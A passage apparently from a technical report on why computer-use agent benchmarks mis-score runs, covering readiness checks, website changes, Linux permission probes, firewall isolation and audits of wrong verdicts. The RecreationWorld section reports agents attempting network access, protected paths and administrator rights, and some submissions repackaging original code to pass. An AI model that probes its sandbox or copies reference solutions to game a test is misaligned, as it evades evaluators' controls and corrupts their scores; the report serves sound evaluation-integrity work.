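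| Method | Tasks with a faulty start | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait of 10 seconds | About 36 | 1 hour |
| Fixed wait of 60 seconds | 0 | 6 hours |
| Readiness signal, checked every second | 0 | Slightly over 1 hour |

The signal has to show that the software is ready for the next step. A running process shows only that the launch has begun. A window with the document's name in its title is better evidence, but the title can appear before Writer has laid out a long text. For the cursor task, a response from Writer to a query about the open document would be a good signal. If no signal arrives within the time limit, the harness should record a faulty start and not hand the machine to the agent.

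XLANG Lab changed the function that opens files. The old version returned as soon as it had sent the command, so key presses could follow while Writer was still loading. The new version is blocking, so it returns only when the opening operation has finished. How well this prevents early key presses depends on what counts as finished.

Some delays affect only the first launch. When Amazon's cloud service creates a virtual disk from a stored image, it copies many parts of the image only when a program first reads them, so LibreOffice took a minute to open on a new machine. XLANG Lab cut the image from 50 to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the disks' speed settings.

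This kind of delay is easy to miss in testing. A builder who runs the setup script twice on one machine may time the second, faster launch and choose a wait that is too short for every new machine. Restoring the machine before each task, as He and colleagues did to remove leftovers, could make the problem worse if each restoration creates a new disk. Opening and closing Writer once before setup would help, but the harness would have to do this on each disk.

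### What a ping leaves untested

The evidence of network access in the Android Studio task was a successful ping. Loading a web page depends on much more, and each layer in this table can fail while the ones above it work. The examples for Steam, NBA.com and speedtest.net come from XLANG Lab's list of problems.

| Layer | What has to work | Example of a fault | Does a ping test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
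| Route | Data travels to the server and back | A firewall drops all outgoing traffic | Yes |
| Name lookup | The machine turns the site's name into a numerical address | The machine uses the wrong name server | Only if the ping uses the name |
| Connection | The server accepts a connection for web traffic | The connection to Steam times out | No |
| Encryption | The browser accepts the server's security certificate | A restored machine has an old date, so the certificate appears not yet valid | No |
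| HTTP status | The server agrees to send the page | NBA.com refuses visitors from some regions | No |
| Page content | The page contains what the task needs | speedtest.net has removed its CSV export | No |

Pinging one server is also a poor test of the route to another. A ping can fail even when websites are reachable, because many firewalls block pings but allow web traffic.

Status 403 means the server understood the request and refused it. The server must be reachable to send that refusal, so a ping or a connection test can pass. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to try to tell people from programs, can arrive with status 200, the normal code for success. A redesigned page usually has status 200 as well. Detecting a CAPTCHA or a redesign in these cases requires checking the page's content.

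For a car-rental task, a short command could test all six layers:

```
curl -sS --fail -L --max-time 20 "$url" | grep -q "Pick-up date"
```

`curl` fetches the page, follows redirects and treats status codes of 400 and above as errors. `grep` then searches the result for a phrase the booking form should contain. If any layer fails, the phrase will normally be missing and the command will report failure.

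The command can still give the wrong result because `curl` doesn't load pages the way the agent's browser does. Rentalcars.com began to load parts of its page only when they were needed, and `curl` would not retrieve that text. A site may also block `curl` but allow Chrome, or the reverse. A better check opens the page in the agent's browser, from the same machine and network address, and looks for the control that the task requires, such as the export button on speedtest.net.

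This more realistic check leaves cookies and browsing history behind, which the harness has to remove without deleting a login that the task needs. It also adds visits to the site, and if 50 machines check the same shop within a minute, the shop may block them. If a task requires a closed network, the connection should fail.

### Proxies, substitute sites and looser verifiers

To work around blocked sites, XLANG Lab added a field to the task file that can route traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that gives the website its own address instead of the test machine's. The lab gave tasks that require a person to pass a verification step a single fixed address, presumably because a change of address could trigger the verification again. It replaced sites that were too heavily protected with similar ones, such as Ticketek for the ticket seller SeatGeek.

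Whether an evaluator needs a proxy depends partly on their location. According to the OSWorld documentation, tasks with missing proxy or account settings will fail and lower the score. Two laboratories could therefore get different results from the same agent because shopping sites treat one laboratory's IP address as suspicious. A proxy can also change the task, since a travel site may show another currency or language to visitors from another country. Substitute websites make the benchmark usable again, but an agent may find Ticketek easier or harder than SeatGeek, so scores from before and after the switch measure slightly different things.

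A redesign can break the verifier even if the agent can use the new page without difficulty. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of a task to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. The verifier finds elements by their exact position in the page's structure, roughly "the second block inside the fourth block". If TripAdvisor inserted a banner above the results, the verifier could check the wrong element and fail a correct search.

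XLANG Lab changed some verifiers to check the web address instead, because it often contains a search's dates and filters. It also added approximate address matching. These checks should survive many redesigns, but they can still break when a site changes its address format, as Apple did for its product-comparison page. Approximate matching also makes it easier for a wrong page to pass.

Booking tasks can stop working even when the website hasn't been redesigned. The lab extended some booking periods from four months to at least eight so that places would be available, and replaced a venue that visitors could no longer reserve.

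XLANG Lab added a field called `possibility_of_env_change` to mark tasks likely to change again. The flag doesn't fix these tasks, but it lets an evaluator calculate the score with and without them. If an agent's score drops six points between March and June and almost all the new failures are on flagged tasks, website changes are the likely cause. The lab also recommends continuous monitoring for future benchmarks, which could show the day a site changed.

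The benchmark's own files were also sometimes unavailable, because the lab had stored them on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked downloads for everyone when demand became too high. Some of these files set up the tasks, and others held the correct results for the verifier. A missing setup file can make a task impossible, while a missing result file may cause a failure only after the agent has finished, when the verifier has nothing to compare its work with. Moving the files to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, solved the immediate problem. Keeping a local copy of each file, with a hash to confirm its contents, would remove the need to download the files during a run.

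### One Google account on many machines

Eight OSWorld tasks require a Google Drive account, and they may fail to start even if the evaluator follows the instructions. Google can demand extra verification when a login comes from a new network address or device, and its bot detection may reject an automated login. Running tasks in parallel probably makes these problems more likely, since one account then appears to log in from many computers within minutes.

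Sharing an account can also cause conflicts between runs that log in successfully. Suppose machines A and B use the same Drive account, and A has to create a folder while B has to delete old files. If B's setup clears the Drive while A's agent is working, the folder disappears and A's agent gets a false fail. If an earlier run on a third machine has already created the right folder, A's agent may get a false pass. Restoring the virtual machines prevents neither error, as with the Steam cart.

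One account per machine would avoid the conflict. With a single account, an evaluator could run the eight tasks in sequence, as STAGE-Claw did with its calendar tasks, using a fixed address and resetting the Drive before each task. Before each task, the evaluator should also check that the account is logged in and that the Drive contains only the expected files.

Most evaluators leave out the eight Drive tasks and report a score on the remaining 361. Xie and colleagues allow this but ask evaluators, in the OSWorld documentation, to state which set they used. An agent that passes 325 of the 361 tasks scores 90.0%. If the evaluator included the Drive tasks and all eight failed at login, its score would be 88.1%.

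### When the site changes after the check

Five minutes after a pre-run check passes, a shop's website may block the agent or a hotel may sell its last room. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

*EnvOS*, which Kadu and colleagues released in October 2026, creates such changes deliberately. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment. After the booking site has shown the agent the location of a session, the harness changes that location in the database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page gave no further information, in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when it displayed the new location. Checking the session page before the run would not have revealed the problem, because the location changes during the run.

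In an insurance task, the payment limit changed after the agent had read it. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without a reminder and succeeded in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one. The instruction mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have encouraged a second look. Still, the change affected the two models so differently that an evaluator cannot correct for such changes by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

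In EnvOS, the verifier accounts for the change, so an agent that misses it should fail. On a live website, the verifier itself can be out of date. If a hotel's price rises during the run and the verifier still uses the old price, it will wrongly fail an agent that checks again and reports the new one.

Longer runs have more time to go wrong. If a site becomes unavailable at a constant rate λ, the chance that this happens during a run of length T is

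1 − e^(−λT)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives task times from tests that simulated delays on OSWorld 2.0: about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At a hypothetical rate of 2% per hour, the chance of an interruption during a task would be 1.3% for Astra and 2.5% for Sol. On a real site, the rate also depends on the agent, because rapid clicking can trigger bot detection.

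Repeating the check after the run can catch some problems that began after the first check. If the page worked at the start and shows a CAPTCHA at the end, someone should inspect the run before counting it. The second check doesn't show when the CAPTCHA appeared, and the agent may have finished with the site by then. The site could also go down briefly during the run and still pass both checks. A log of every page's address, time and status would settle most of these cases.

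The second check must not change the state being scored. Some OSWorld verifiers inspect the browser's active tab, so a check that opened a new tab before scoring could turn a correct result into a fail. Running the check after the export, or in a separate browser on the same network connection, is safer.

Kadu and colleagues divide the work similarly, and their tests before the run also cover the timing of the change. Each test ends in a pass, a violation or a "monitor error", and an inconclusive test does not count as a pass. This is a good rule for website checks, since a timeout might otherwise let a run go ahead. One planned experiment was never run on a model because the page did not fit on the screen in 18 of 144 page checks and 4 of 404 values were unreadable.

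The harness records both the page that the server sent and the image that the model received, because the server can send a page without the model receiving an image of it. After the run, separate code re-examines this evidence. The harness applies rules fixed in advance to check whether the run was valid before it checks whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise, an evaluator might look for reasons to invalidate a run only when a favoured agent had failed.

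These later checks can also be wrong. Kadu and colleagues had another AI agent design test cases from stored runs, with 39 corrupted records and 16 sound ones. Their system accepted 12 of the corrupted records and rejected three of the sound ones, although the researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts. They also found 11 defects during development, and in seven cases the faulty code had already produced a verdict on a model.

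### Live sites or local copies

OSWorld 2.0 largely replaces live websites with 31 self-hosted ones, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. *OSWORLD 2.0* explains that live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and accumulate histories that nobody can reproduce. On the self-hosted bank website, the harness can set every balance before the run and read the stored transactions afterwards. The researchers can still choose what changes during a task and when, for example by sending the agent an email halfway through.

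Using copies of websites makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic. People encounter CAPTCHAs, unfamiliar redesigns and slow pages, and an agent that cannot handle them is less useful. A high score on 31 copies without these problems may overstate how well an agent would do on the open web. The copies can also contain bugs that a commercial site would have fixed, and repeating the run would not reveal them because every agent would encounter the same bugs each time.

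Local copies of websites seem clearly better for comparing two agents, because a difference of a few points means little if a shop's site blocked one agent and admitted the other. But they can't fully replace real hotel sites for estimating how often an agent can book a real hotel. An evaluator could rank agents on local copies and report a small set of live tasks separately, with the date and network location of each run.

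Self-hosting has not removed every connection problem. In their tests, the OSWorld 2.0 researchers routed all web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes a machine look like a home computer. Some agents still browsed the open web. The benchmark also changes. According to Steel.dev, the releases of 24 June and 8 August 2026 differ in tasks and grading. Unlike an online shop's redesign, these changes have version numbers, so evaluators can report which release they used.

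### Flawed tasks and a score of 90%

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 repair and judged that about 10% of the 361 tasks still had serious errors. About 10% relied on live data from the internet, and Epoch AI did not report how many tasks were in both groups. One reviewer inspected every task, a second examined a random sample, and the published percentages count the cases on which both agreed.

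Checking the environment would not catch most of the errors Epoch AI describes. One task's reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. A car-rental verifier requires pick-up and return at noon, although the instruction gives only the dates. A third check is too lenient: a task about zooming out of a spreadsheet accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. A reference solution that followed the instruction could have exposed the first two errors, and a deliberately bad attempt could have exposed the third.

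Let e be the share of flawed tasks and q the share of those that a perfect agent would pass anyway. Its highest possible score is then

1 − e(1 − q)

With e = 0.1, the ceiling is 90% if the agent fails every flawed task and 95% if it passes half of them. The leading score, 90.2%, is already within this range. First and second place are 4.2 points apart, or about 15 tasks. At this value of e, about 36 tasks are flawed, so they could account for all of the gap or none of it.

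The estimate may no longer fit the current benchmark. Epoch AI examined a version from when the best scores were just under 70%, and the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since July 2025 alone. Further repairs would raise the ceiling, and would raise scores even if the agents did not improve, which makes it hard to compare results from 2025 and 2026.

It is unclear how much the July repair changed. XLANG Lab reports that the repair mainly altered verifiers and left instructions alone where possible, but Epoch AI counts changes to most instructions. Small wording edits might explain the difference.

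Chance also matters at this level. Each of the two leading results comes from a single run, so a website that was down for an hour could have made either agent fail several tasks. XLANG Lab publishes the records of verified runs, and someone could use them to sort the leader's roughly 35 failures into agent errors, flawed tasks and blocked pages. Scoring intermediate steps would make that easier. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. A run that stopped at a CAPTCHA would meet the subgoals before it but none that depended on the blocked page.

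## RecreationWorld: testing permissions and network limits from the agent's own account

Many OSWorld tasks need web access, but allowing it in RecreationWorld would make the score mean little. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released RecreationWorld in September 2026. Each task gives the agent a running application, called the reference, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent may operate the reference as much as it likes but should not see the source code. The desktop and phone applications are open source, so an agent with an open network connection could download the code, and an agent with access to the wrong folder could copy it from the disk.

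*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba's Token Hub group, describes a benchmark of 250 tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Hidden tests compare the agent's program with a reference program. The researchers kept only tests that the reference passes, so a copied program would score close to 100%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 58.1%. Leaks would inflate weak agents' scores most. Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 9.2%, and copying five of every 50 programs would have roughly doubled that, to about 18%.

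The agent must also be able to write files, compile them and run the result. It has up to 20 hours per task, and a program that doesn't build or start scores zero. Its account therefore needs full access to one folder and none to several others.

### Owners, groups and mode bits

On Linux, every file and folder has an owner, a group and a set of permissions called mode bits. These determine whether the owner, members of the group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. Programmers write them as three digits, one for each of those categories, and each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Mode 755 lets the owner do all three and everyone else read and execute, while mode 700 gives access only to the owner.

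On a folder, the read bit lets a user list the names inside, the execute bit lets them pass through to the files, and the write bit lets them create, rename and delete entries. Whether a user can delete a file therefore normally depends on the folder's permissions, not the file's.

These rules mostly don't apply to root, the administrator account. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists the privileges that make up root's power, including `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets a program bypass the checks on reading, writing and executing files. A write test run as root therefore proves little about the agent account, because it would also succeed in a folder that the agent cannot write to. This matters in Gym-Anything, where the setup scripts run as root and the agent works as `ga`.

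### A folder in which the agent cannot save

Gym-Anything's DNS-counting task for Wireshark can illustrate the problem, although the fault here is invented. The agent has to open `dns.cap` in the folder `/home/ga/Documents/captures` and save its count in the same folder. Suppose the setup script creates the folder and copies the recording into it. Because the script runs as root, a listing of the folder shows this:

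```
drwxr-xr-x  2  root  root  4096  captures
```

The `d` marks a folder, and the next nine characters are the permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. The owner and the group are both called root. The agent account is not root and not in the root group, so the last three characters, `r-x`, apply to it. They allow reading and passing through the folder but not writing to it.

Wireshark opens the recording normally, and the start screenshot looks right. The problem appears only after the agent has filtered the traffic and counted 19 queries, when the system refuses to let it save the count to a file. The verifier finds no file and records a false fail. Saving the count in the Documents folder would not help, because the verifier looks for it in `captures`.

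Some agents might be able to fix the folder themselves, because the environment's configuration can give the agent account administrator rights, which would let the agent change the folder's owner from a terminal. But in the published checklist prompt for their screenshot verifier, Aggarwal and colleagues suggest a common integrity check that the agent used the graphical interface and not terminal commands. In a task for PsychoPy, a program for building psychology experiments, this kind of check flagged an agent that had written a working script through the terminal because it could not operate the required editor. An agent that repaired the folder through the terminal could be flagged too.

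Adding `chown -R ga:ga /home/ga/Documents/captures` to the end of the setup script fixes this by making `ga` the owner of the folder and its contents. If the recording should stay unchanged, the script can change the owner of the folder alone, but `ga` could still delete or replace the file.

### A probe file in the exact output folder

Reading the mode bits would have exposed this fault, but other faults leave the bits looking normal. It is safer to try what the agent will have to do, from the agent's account and in the folder that the task names:

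```
sudo -u ga sh -c '
  p=/home/ga/Documents/captures/.probe-$$
  head -c 1000000 /dev/zero > "$p" &&
  echo again > "$p" &&
  mv "$p" "$p.new" &&
  rm "$p.new"
' || { rm -f /home/ga/Documents/captures/.probe-*; exit 1; }
```

The first line switches from root to `ga`. The next commands create a one-megabyte file, rewrite it, rename it and delete it. If a step fails, root removes whatever is left and the script exits with an error. As with the deletion check in the flight-report task, this helps only if the harness then stops the run.

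The probe tests renaming as well as writing because some programs save directly into the existing file, while others write a new file and rename it over the old one. Suppose a setup script leaves an empty report owned by `ga` in a folder owned by root. A program that writes into the report will succeed, but one that tries to replace it will fail, so two agents could get different scores because they chose different text editors.

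The table compares this probe with a write test run as root.

| Fault | Write test as root | Probe as `ga` |
|---|---|---|
| Root owns the output folder, with mode 755 | Succeeds | Fails |
| The folder is on a read-only mount | Fails | Fails |
| The disk is full except for root's reserve | Succeeds | Fails if the probe file is large enough |
| The folder belongs to a different user number | Usually succeeds | Fails |
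| The output is in `/tmp`, where root already owns a file of that name | Succeeds | Succeeds, although the agent cannot save |

A mount attaches a disk or folder from the host computer at a path inside the environment. Gym-Anything's mounts are read-only by default, so even root cannot write to them, though the folder's mode bits may still appear to allow writing.

On a nearly full disk, the agent can run out of room while root's scripts still work, because the common Linux file system ext4 reserves 5% of its space for root by default. Creating an empty probe file may still succeed, since it needs almost no space. The probe should be about as large as the output the task requires, which for a video-editing task could be hundreds of megabytes.

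Mismatched user numbers mainly affect containers, which are isolated environments that share the host's operating-system kernel. Linux stores a file's owner as a number and looks up the name separately. If the evaluator's account on a laptop is number 1000 and `ga` is also number 1000 inside the container, the agent can save to a shared folder. On a server where the evaluator is number 1017, the same folder appears to belong to another user, and the agent cannot save to it. Gym-Anything's configuration can set each account's numbers, so a builder can match them to the host's, but an evaluator still has to run the probe on each new host.

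Passing the probe doesn't guarantee that the application can save. Some Linux packaging systems confine a program to certain folders regardless of its user's permissions, so a browser could fail to save where a shell command succeeded. A trial save from the application itself would test this directly, but would leave another file to remove.

### The special rules of /tmp

The last row of the table concerns `/tmp`, where every account may create files. The folder has an extra permission called the sticky bit, so only a file's owner, the folder's owner or the administrator can delete or rename that file.

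The sticky bit helps protect the harness's records. Gym-Anything's setup script writes `/tmp/task_start_timestamp` as root. With the usual mode of 644, `ga` can read the timestamp but cannot change, delete or replace it. This protection is lost if the script makes the file writable for everyone or if `ga` has administrator rights.

The same rule can block an agent. If an earlier setup left `/tmp/report.txt` owned by root, the agent can neither overwrite nor delete it. A test write to a different file name would succeed and miss the problem, so for outputs in `/tmp` the check also has to confirm that the exact file name is free.

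Linux has a further rule that can stop root too. A program opening a file for writing can ask the system to create it if it does not exist. The setting `fs.protected_regular` restricts such requests, according to sysctl-explorer's *protected_regular*, a copy of the kernel documentation. At 0, it does nothing. At 1, in a sticky folder that everyone can write to, the system refuses the request if the file belongs to someone else, unless the file's owner also owns the folder. At 2, the rule also covers sticky folders that a group can write to. According to *namei* in the kunit/linux repository, the kernel change that introduced the rule, it is meant to make it harder to plant false data where a program expects its own file.

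Suppose the setting is 1 and root owns `/tmp`. Overwriting an existing file there with an ordinary shell command then has these results:

| Owner and mode of the existing file | Who tries to overwrite it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ga`, mode 644 | `ga` | Works |
| root, mode 644 | `ga` | Fails under the ordinary permissions |
| root, mode 666 | `ga` | Works, because root also owns the folder |
| `ga`, mode 644 | root | Fails under `fs.protected_regular` |

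The last row is easy to overlook. If `/tmp/task_result.json` belongs to `ga`, perhaps because someone tested the export script from that account, the real export script fails when it runs as root. The verifier then has nothing to read, even if the agent did everything right. In a May 2020 kernel mailing-list thread about a "regression affecting root", one user found it odd that the refusal depended on who owned the folder. Kujau (2020) replied that, according to the documentation, this appeared to be intentional.

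Deleting the old file before writing avoids the refusal. So does writing the result under a temporary name and then renaming it, as suggested for the flight report. Keeping the harness's files in a separate folder that only root can write to would be simpler. The `/proc/sys/fs/protected_regular` setting differs between machines, so an evaluator who sees the export script fail on only one machine should compare the setting's values.

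### What RecreationWorld closes on each platform

RecreationWorld runs the agent under an account without administrator rights on every platform. Before each run, a probe running under that account confirms that the agent can write to its workspace and cannot read the protected folders. Both checks are necessary because root would pass the first, and an account with no permissions would pass the second.

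The probe uses the agent's exact identity or access token. On Windows, a token is the record attached to a running program that lists its account, groups and privileges. Two programs under the same account can have different tokens, for example if one started with administrator rights, so a test run under the right account but with the wrong token could still give misleading results.

This table summarises the boundaries that *RECREATIONWORLD* describes. In each case the agent must still reach the AI model that controls it, which usually runs on a remote server.

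| Platform | Closed to the agent | Outbound network | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | The reference's files and the harness's folders, all with mode 700 | A filter on the agent's user number allows only local connections and the model | The filter would not hold if the agent gained administrator rights |
| macOS | The reference's source, built application and tests | A block on the whole machine, with exceptions for the model, name lookup and the control channel | The exceptions have to stay open |
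| Windows | The reference, the tests and the harness, through explicit denials | A block on the whole machine, with exceptions for the model and, if needed, name lookup | The exceptions have to stay open |
| Android | The reference's files on the host, and the tests | Stored build files and no real credentials, but no confirmed filter | The installed reference stays on the emulator, and the network may not be fully closed |
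| Web | The captured answers and the scoring program | No route out, only relays to the local copy of the site and to the model | The browser has to receive the site's own code |

Permissions are looser on the web tasks because a browser cannot show a page without receiving its code. Agents may inspect the code but must write their own version. An automatic audit looks for submissions that repackage the original and caps their score at 10%. The researchers document one such submission that the audit caught and another that it missed.

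RecreationWorld treats a failed preflight probe as an infrastructure fault, and a failed isolation check invalidates the run without lowering the model's score. The cap on copied websites does lower the score, which seems right because the agent chose to copy the site but did not set up the machine.

Blocking access to a program's files doesn't always hide how it was built. In one Ubuntu task, the permissions stopped an agent from reading the reference's program files, but it still learned which interface toolkit the developers had used from other information on the machine. This hardly helped the agent, which passed 3.6% of the programmatic tests and 6.3% of the visual ones. A probe can test only the paths its author lists, and this information was outside them.

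### Why an instruction is not enough

To judge whether telling an agent not to look for the source code would be enough, the researchers searched the records of four models for commands aimed at the outside network, protected paths, the reference's installed files or administrator rights. All four models issued such commands. GLM-5.3 had the highest average in each category. Its rate of network attempts was 1.57 times that of GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second on network attempts but had the fewest commands aimed at protected paths.

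These counts include blocked and failed commands, and they don't measure bad intent. A programmer who needs a library normally downloads it, and an agent that tries to do the same on a closed machine has made a network attempt. Still, the counts support the researchers' conclusion that a benchmark must enforce its limits rather than rely on the prompt.

RecreationWorld also compared the finished programs with the originals, line by line, after removing comments and common phrases. On the four platforms where source code was available, the median overlap was between 0.014% and 0.088% of the original's lines, and the highest for any program was 3.2%. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, whether through a leak or from memory. The comparison would not detect code that an agent had copied and then rewritten with different names.

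### Testing that a connection fails

Checking that the network is closed takes more care than it might seem. A failed connection could mean that the firewall works, but the test server might be down or its address misspelled. The check therefore needs a control, a server that the harness can reach at that moment and the agent cannot. The Windows version of RecreationWorld follows this sequence:

1. Save the existing firewall settings.
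2. Block outbound connections by default and add the exceptions for this run.
3. Confirm that the new settings are in force.
4. Confirm that the model's server is still reachable.
5. If a control server is available, confirm that a direct connection to it fails.
6. After the run, restore the old settings and confirm that no temporary rules remain.

If any of the first five steps fails, the agent does not start. Step 4 catches a firewall that also blocks the model, which would leave the agent unable to act. If step 6 fails, the run is invalid even though the agent has already finished. This may discard up to 20 hours of sound work, but a firewall in an unexpected state could mean that something changed the rules during the run.

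Tests of protected files need the same kind of control. A read probe will fail if its path is misspelled, just as it would if the folder were properly closed, so the harness should first confirm from its own account that the file exists.

The account matters for network tests as much as for write tests. RecreationWorld's Ubuntu filter applies only to the agent's user ID, so a connection test run as root would succeed even on a correctly closed machine. Gym-Anything's configuration can also set network access for each account, in which case a successful ping from root would not show whether `ga` has access. On RecreationWorld's macOS and Windows machines, the firewall applies to every account, so the choice of account matters less.

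### Declaring what each task needs

Whether a connection test should succeed depends on the task. In Gym-Anything, the Android Studio task probably has to download libraries. The Wireshark task needs no connection, and an open one might be a problem because an agent might find the contents of `dns.cap`, one of Wireshark's official sample recordings, described online. Item 10 of the audit checklist covers only whether a task has the connection it needs, so both tasks would pass on an open network.

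A harness can check the network properly only if each task declares what it expects:

| Declared policy | What must work | What must fail | Wrong score if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The sites that the task uses | Nothing | False fail: the agent cannot reach a site it needs |
| Listed addresses only | Every listed address | A control server that is not on the list | False fail if a listed address is blocked; false pass if others are open |
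| Closed, except for the model | Local services and the model | Any other connection | False pass: the agent finds the answer online |

The layered tests from OSWorld's websites apply to the open policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, declares the permissions a task requires in the task's code, using a function that returns them. In one example from its documentation, the agent reaches a second machine with a graphics processor over the internet, so the task has to request internet access.

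Gym-Anything also has network settings, but they are in the environment's configuration file, which all tasks for an application share. If one Wireshark task needed a download and another had to run without network access, a builder would probably have to create two environments or change the firewall in the setup scripts.

Closing the network also means that everything an agent might reasonably download has to be on the machine already. RecreationWorld installs the common compilers and libraries in advance and stores Android's build files locally. It also leaves out applications that depend on a login or a remote service, and uses Android apps that do not ask for internet access, so that the reference application behaves normally with the network closed. A builder can test this setup by compiling a small sample program from the agent's account after the firewall is in place. If the sample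 is compiled earlier, the build might download a missing library without anyone noticing, and the agent's own build would then fail hours later.

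## Recorded failures that were not the agent's, and how to score invalid runs

When a build fails hours into a run because a library is missing, the harness records an ordinary failure. Someone has to review the runs one at a time to find out how many recorded failures have causes like this. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit from July 2026, covers 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. The researchers judged 23 of those verdicts, or 15.3%, to be wrong.

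### An audit of 150 failures

Of the 150 runs, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified. The other 93 came from four benchmarks in AgentRewardBench, a public collection of recorded web-agent runs. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of websites, WorkArena uses the business platform ServiceNow, and AssistantBench has questions that require the open web.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in every run. They sorted the failures into agent failures, verifier errors (the agent did the task and the verifier rejected it), broken tasks and unclear cases. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs without seeing the AI labels. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

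| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Verifier errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. In WebArena, every error came from the verifier. For example, one agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, but the verifier's text matching rejected the answer. In AssistantBench, the problem was access to the open web. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. WorkArena's verifiers read the ServiceNow records directly and gave no wrong verdicts out of 24,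 which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The 95% interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, which accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement among the raters. On the 104 runs that all four raters labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. These runs are harder than average because they include every run on which the models disagreed, but another panel could plausibly have reached a rather different overall rate.

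Errors at this rate would move a published score by several points. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks. At the audit's rates, about 6.4 of its 60 failures are verifier errors and should be passes, while 2.8 come from broken tasks and should not count at all. If the 40 passes are all genuine, the corrected score is

(40 + 6.4) / (100 − 2.8) ≈ 47.7%

### What an environment check could have caught

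In 16 of the 23 wrong verdicts, the agent had done the work but the verifier rejected it. Checking the environment beforehand would not have changed those verdicts, so it could have caught at most the other seven. It would probably have caught fewer, because the "broken task" label also covers impossible instructions and outdated reference answers, and a CAPTCHA may appear only after a check has passed.

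The clearest of the seven is an OSWorld task about the battery percentage. Linux lists a computer's batteries and power adapters in the folder `/sys/class/power_supply`. On the released virtual machine this folder was empty because the machine had no battery, so no agent could do the task. A screenshot taken at the start would have looked normal. Listing the folder would have exposed the fault immediately, but only if someone had realised that the task depended on hardware. Running a reference solution would have exposed it without that insight, because the solution would have failed at the same point.

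Restarting the machine does not help here, just as it does not help with a missing program, so the maintainers have to repair the task or drop it for every agent. The audited runs came from OSWorld-Verified, so this task was still impossible after the two months of repairs in 2025. The paper counts two broken OSWorld runs but describes only this one impossible task, so both runs may be attempts at it by different agents.

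Environment faults may also have caused some of the 122 failures that the raters blamed on the agent. The most common diagnosis, given for 36 runs, was that the agent kept repeating an action that changed nothing on the screen. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". That was probably the agent's mistake, but an application that had stopped responding would leave similar screenshots, and the raters would have needed its logs to tell the difference.

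Environment faults were more prominent in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). Eight had environment problems such as too little memory or time, and another 12 had stopped working properly because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. Sixteen had instructions that didn't match the verifier, and some tasks had more than one kind of fault. Still, most of the change in scores came from repairs that centred on verifiers. Five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50% account for about 63% of the total change. Two of the five also received more memory, so the verifier repairs may not explain all of the improvement.

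### The passes that nobody sampled

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it could not detect false passes. Stale files, leftover enrolments and open networks mostly produce false passes, so the 15.3% does not measure how often they distort a score. It also cannot show whether the benchmarks underrate agents overall, because false passes would inflate scores.

Terminal-Bench provides a real case of an environment causing false passes. In the task `overfull-hbox`, a broken environment build left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. A review of only the failed runs would have missed this. After the build was repaired, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

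*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-examined 30 runs labelled as successful in AgentRewardBench, the collection that supplied most of the audited failures, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a phone screenshot. Human annotators had assigned the original labels, so the wrong ones look like errors of judgement and are weak evidence about stale files or faulty machines. They do suggest that auditing passes would reveal many wrong labels.

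### How invalid runs move the score

Let p be the agent's true success rate, f the share of runs that a faulty environment forces to fail, and g the share that it forces to pass. The agent's ability decides only the remaining 1 − f − g, so the expected score is

score = p(1 − f − g) + g

An agent with p = 60% and no forced passes scores 54% if 10% of its runs are forced to fail, and 42% if 30% are. Two laboratories could therefore test equally good agents and publish results 12 points apart. Both fault rates are realistic, since He and colleagues found rates from 10% to 30% on Windows.

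Faults also shrink real differences between agents. If faults make 30% of runs fail regardless of the agent, agents with true success rates of 60% and 50% score 42% and 35%, so a ten-point lead becomes seven points. With the same number of tasks, the smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance.

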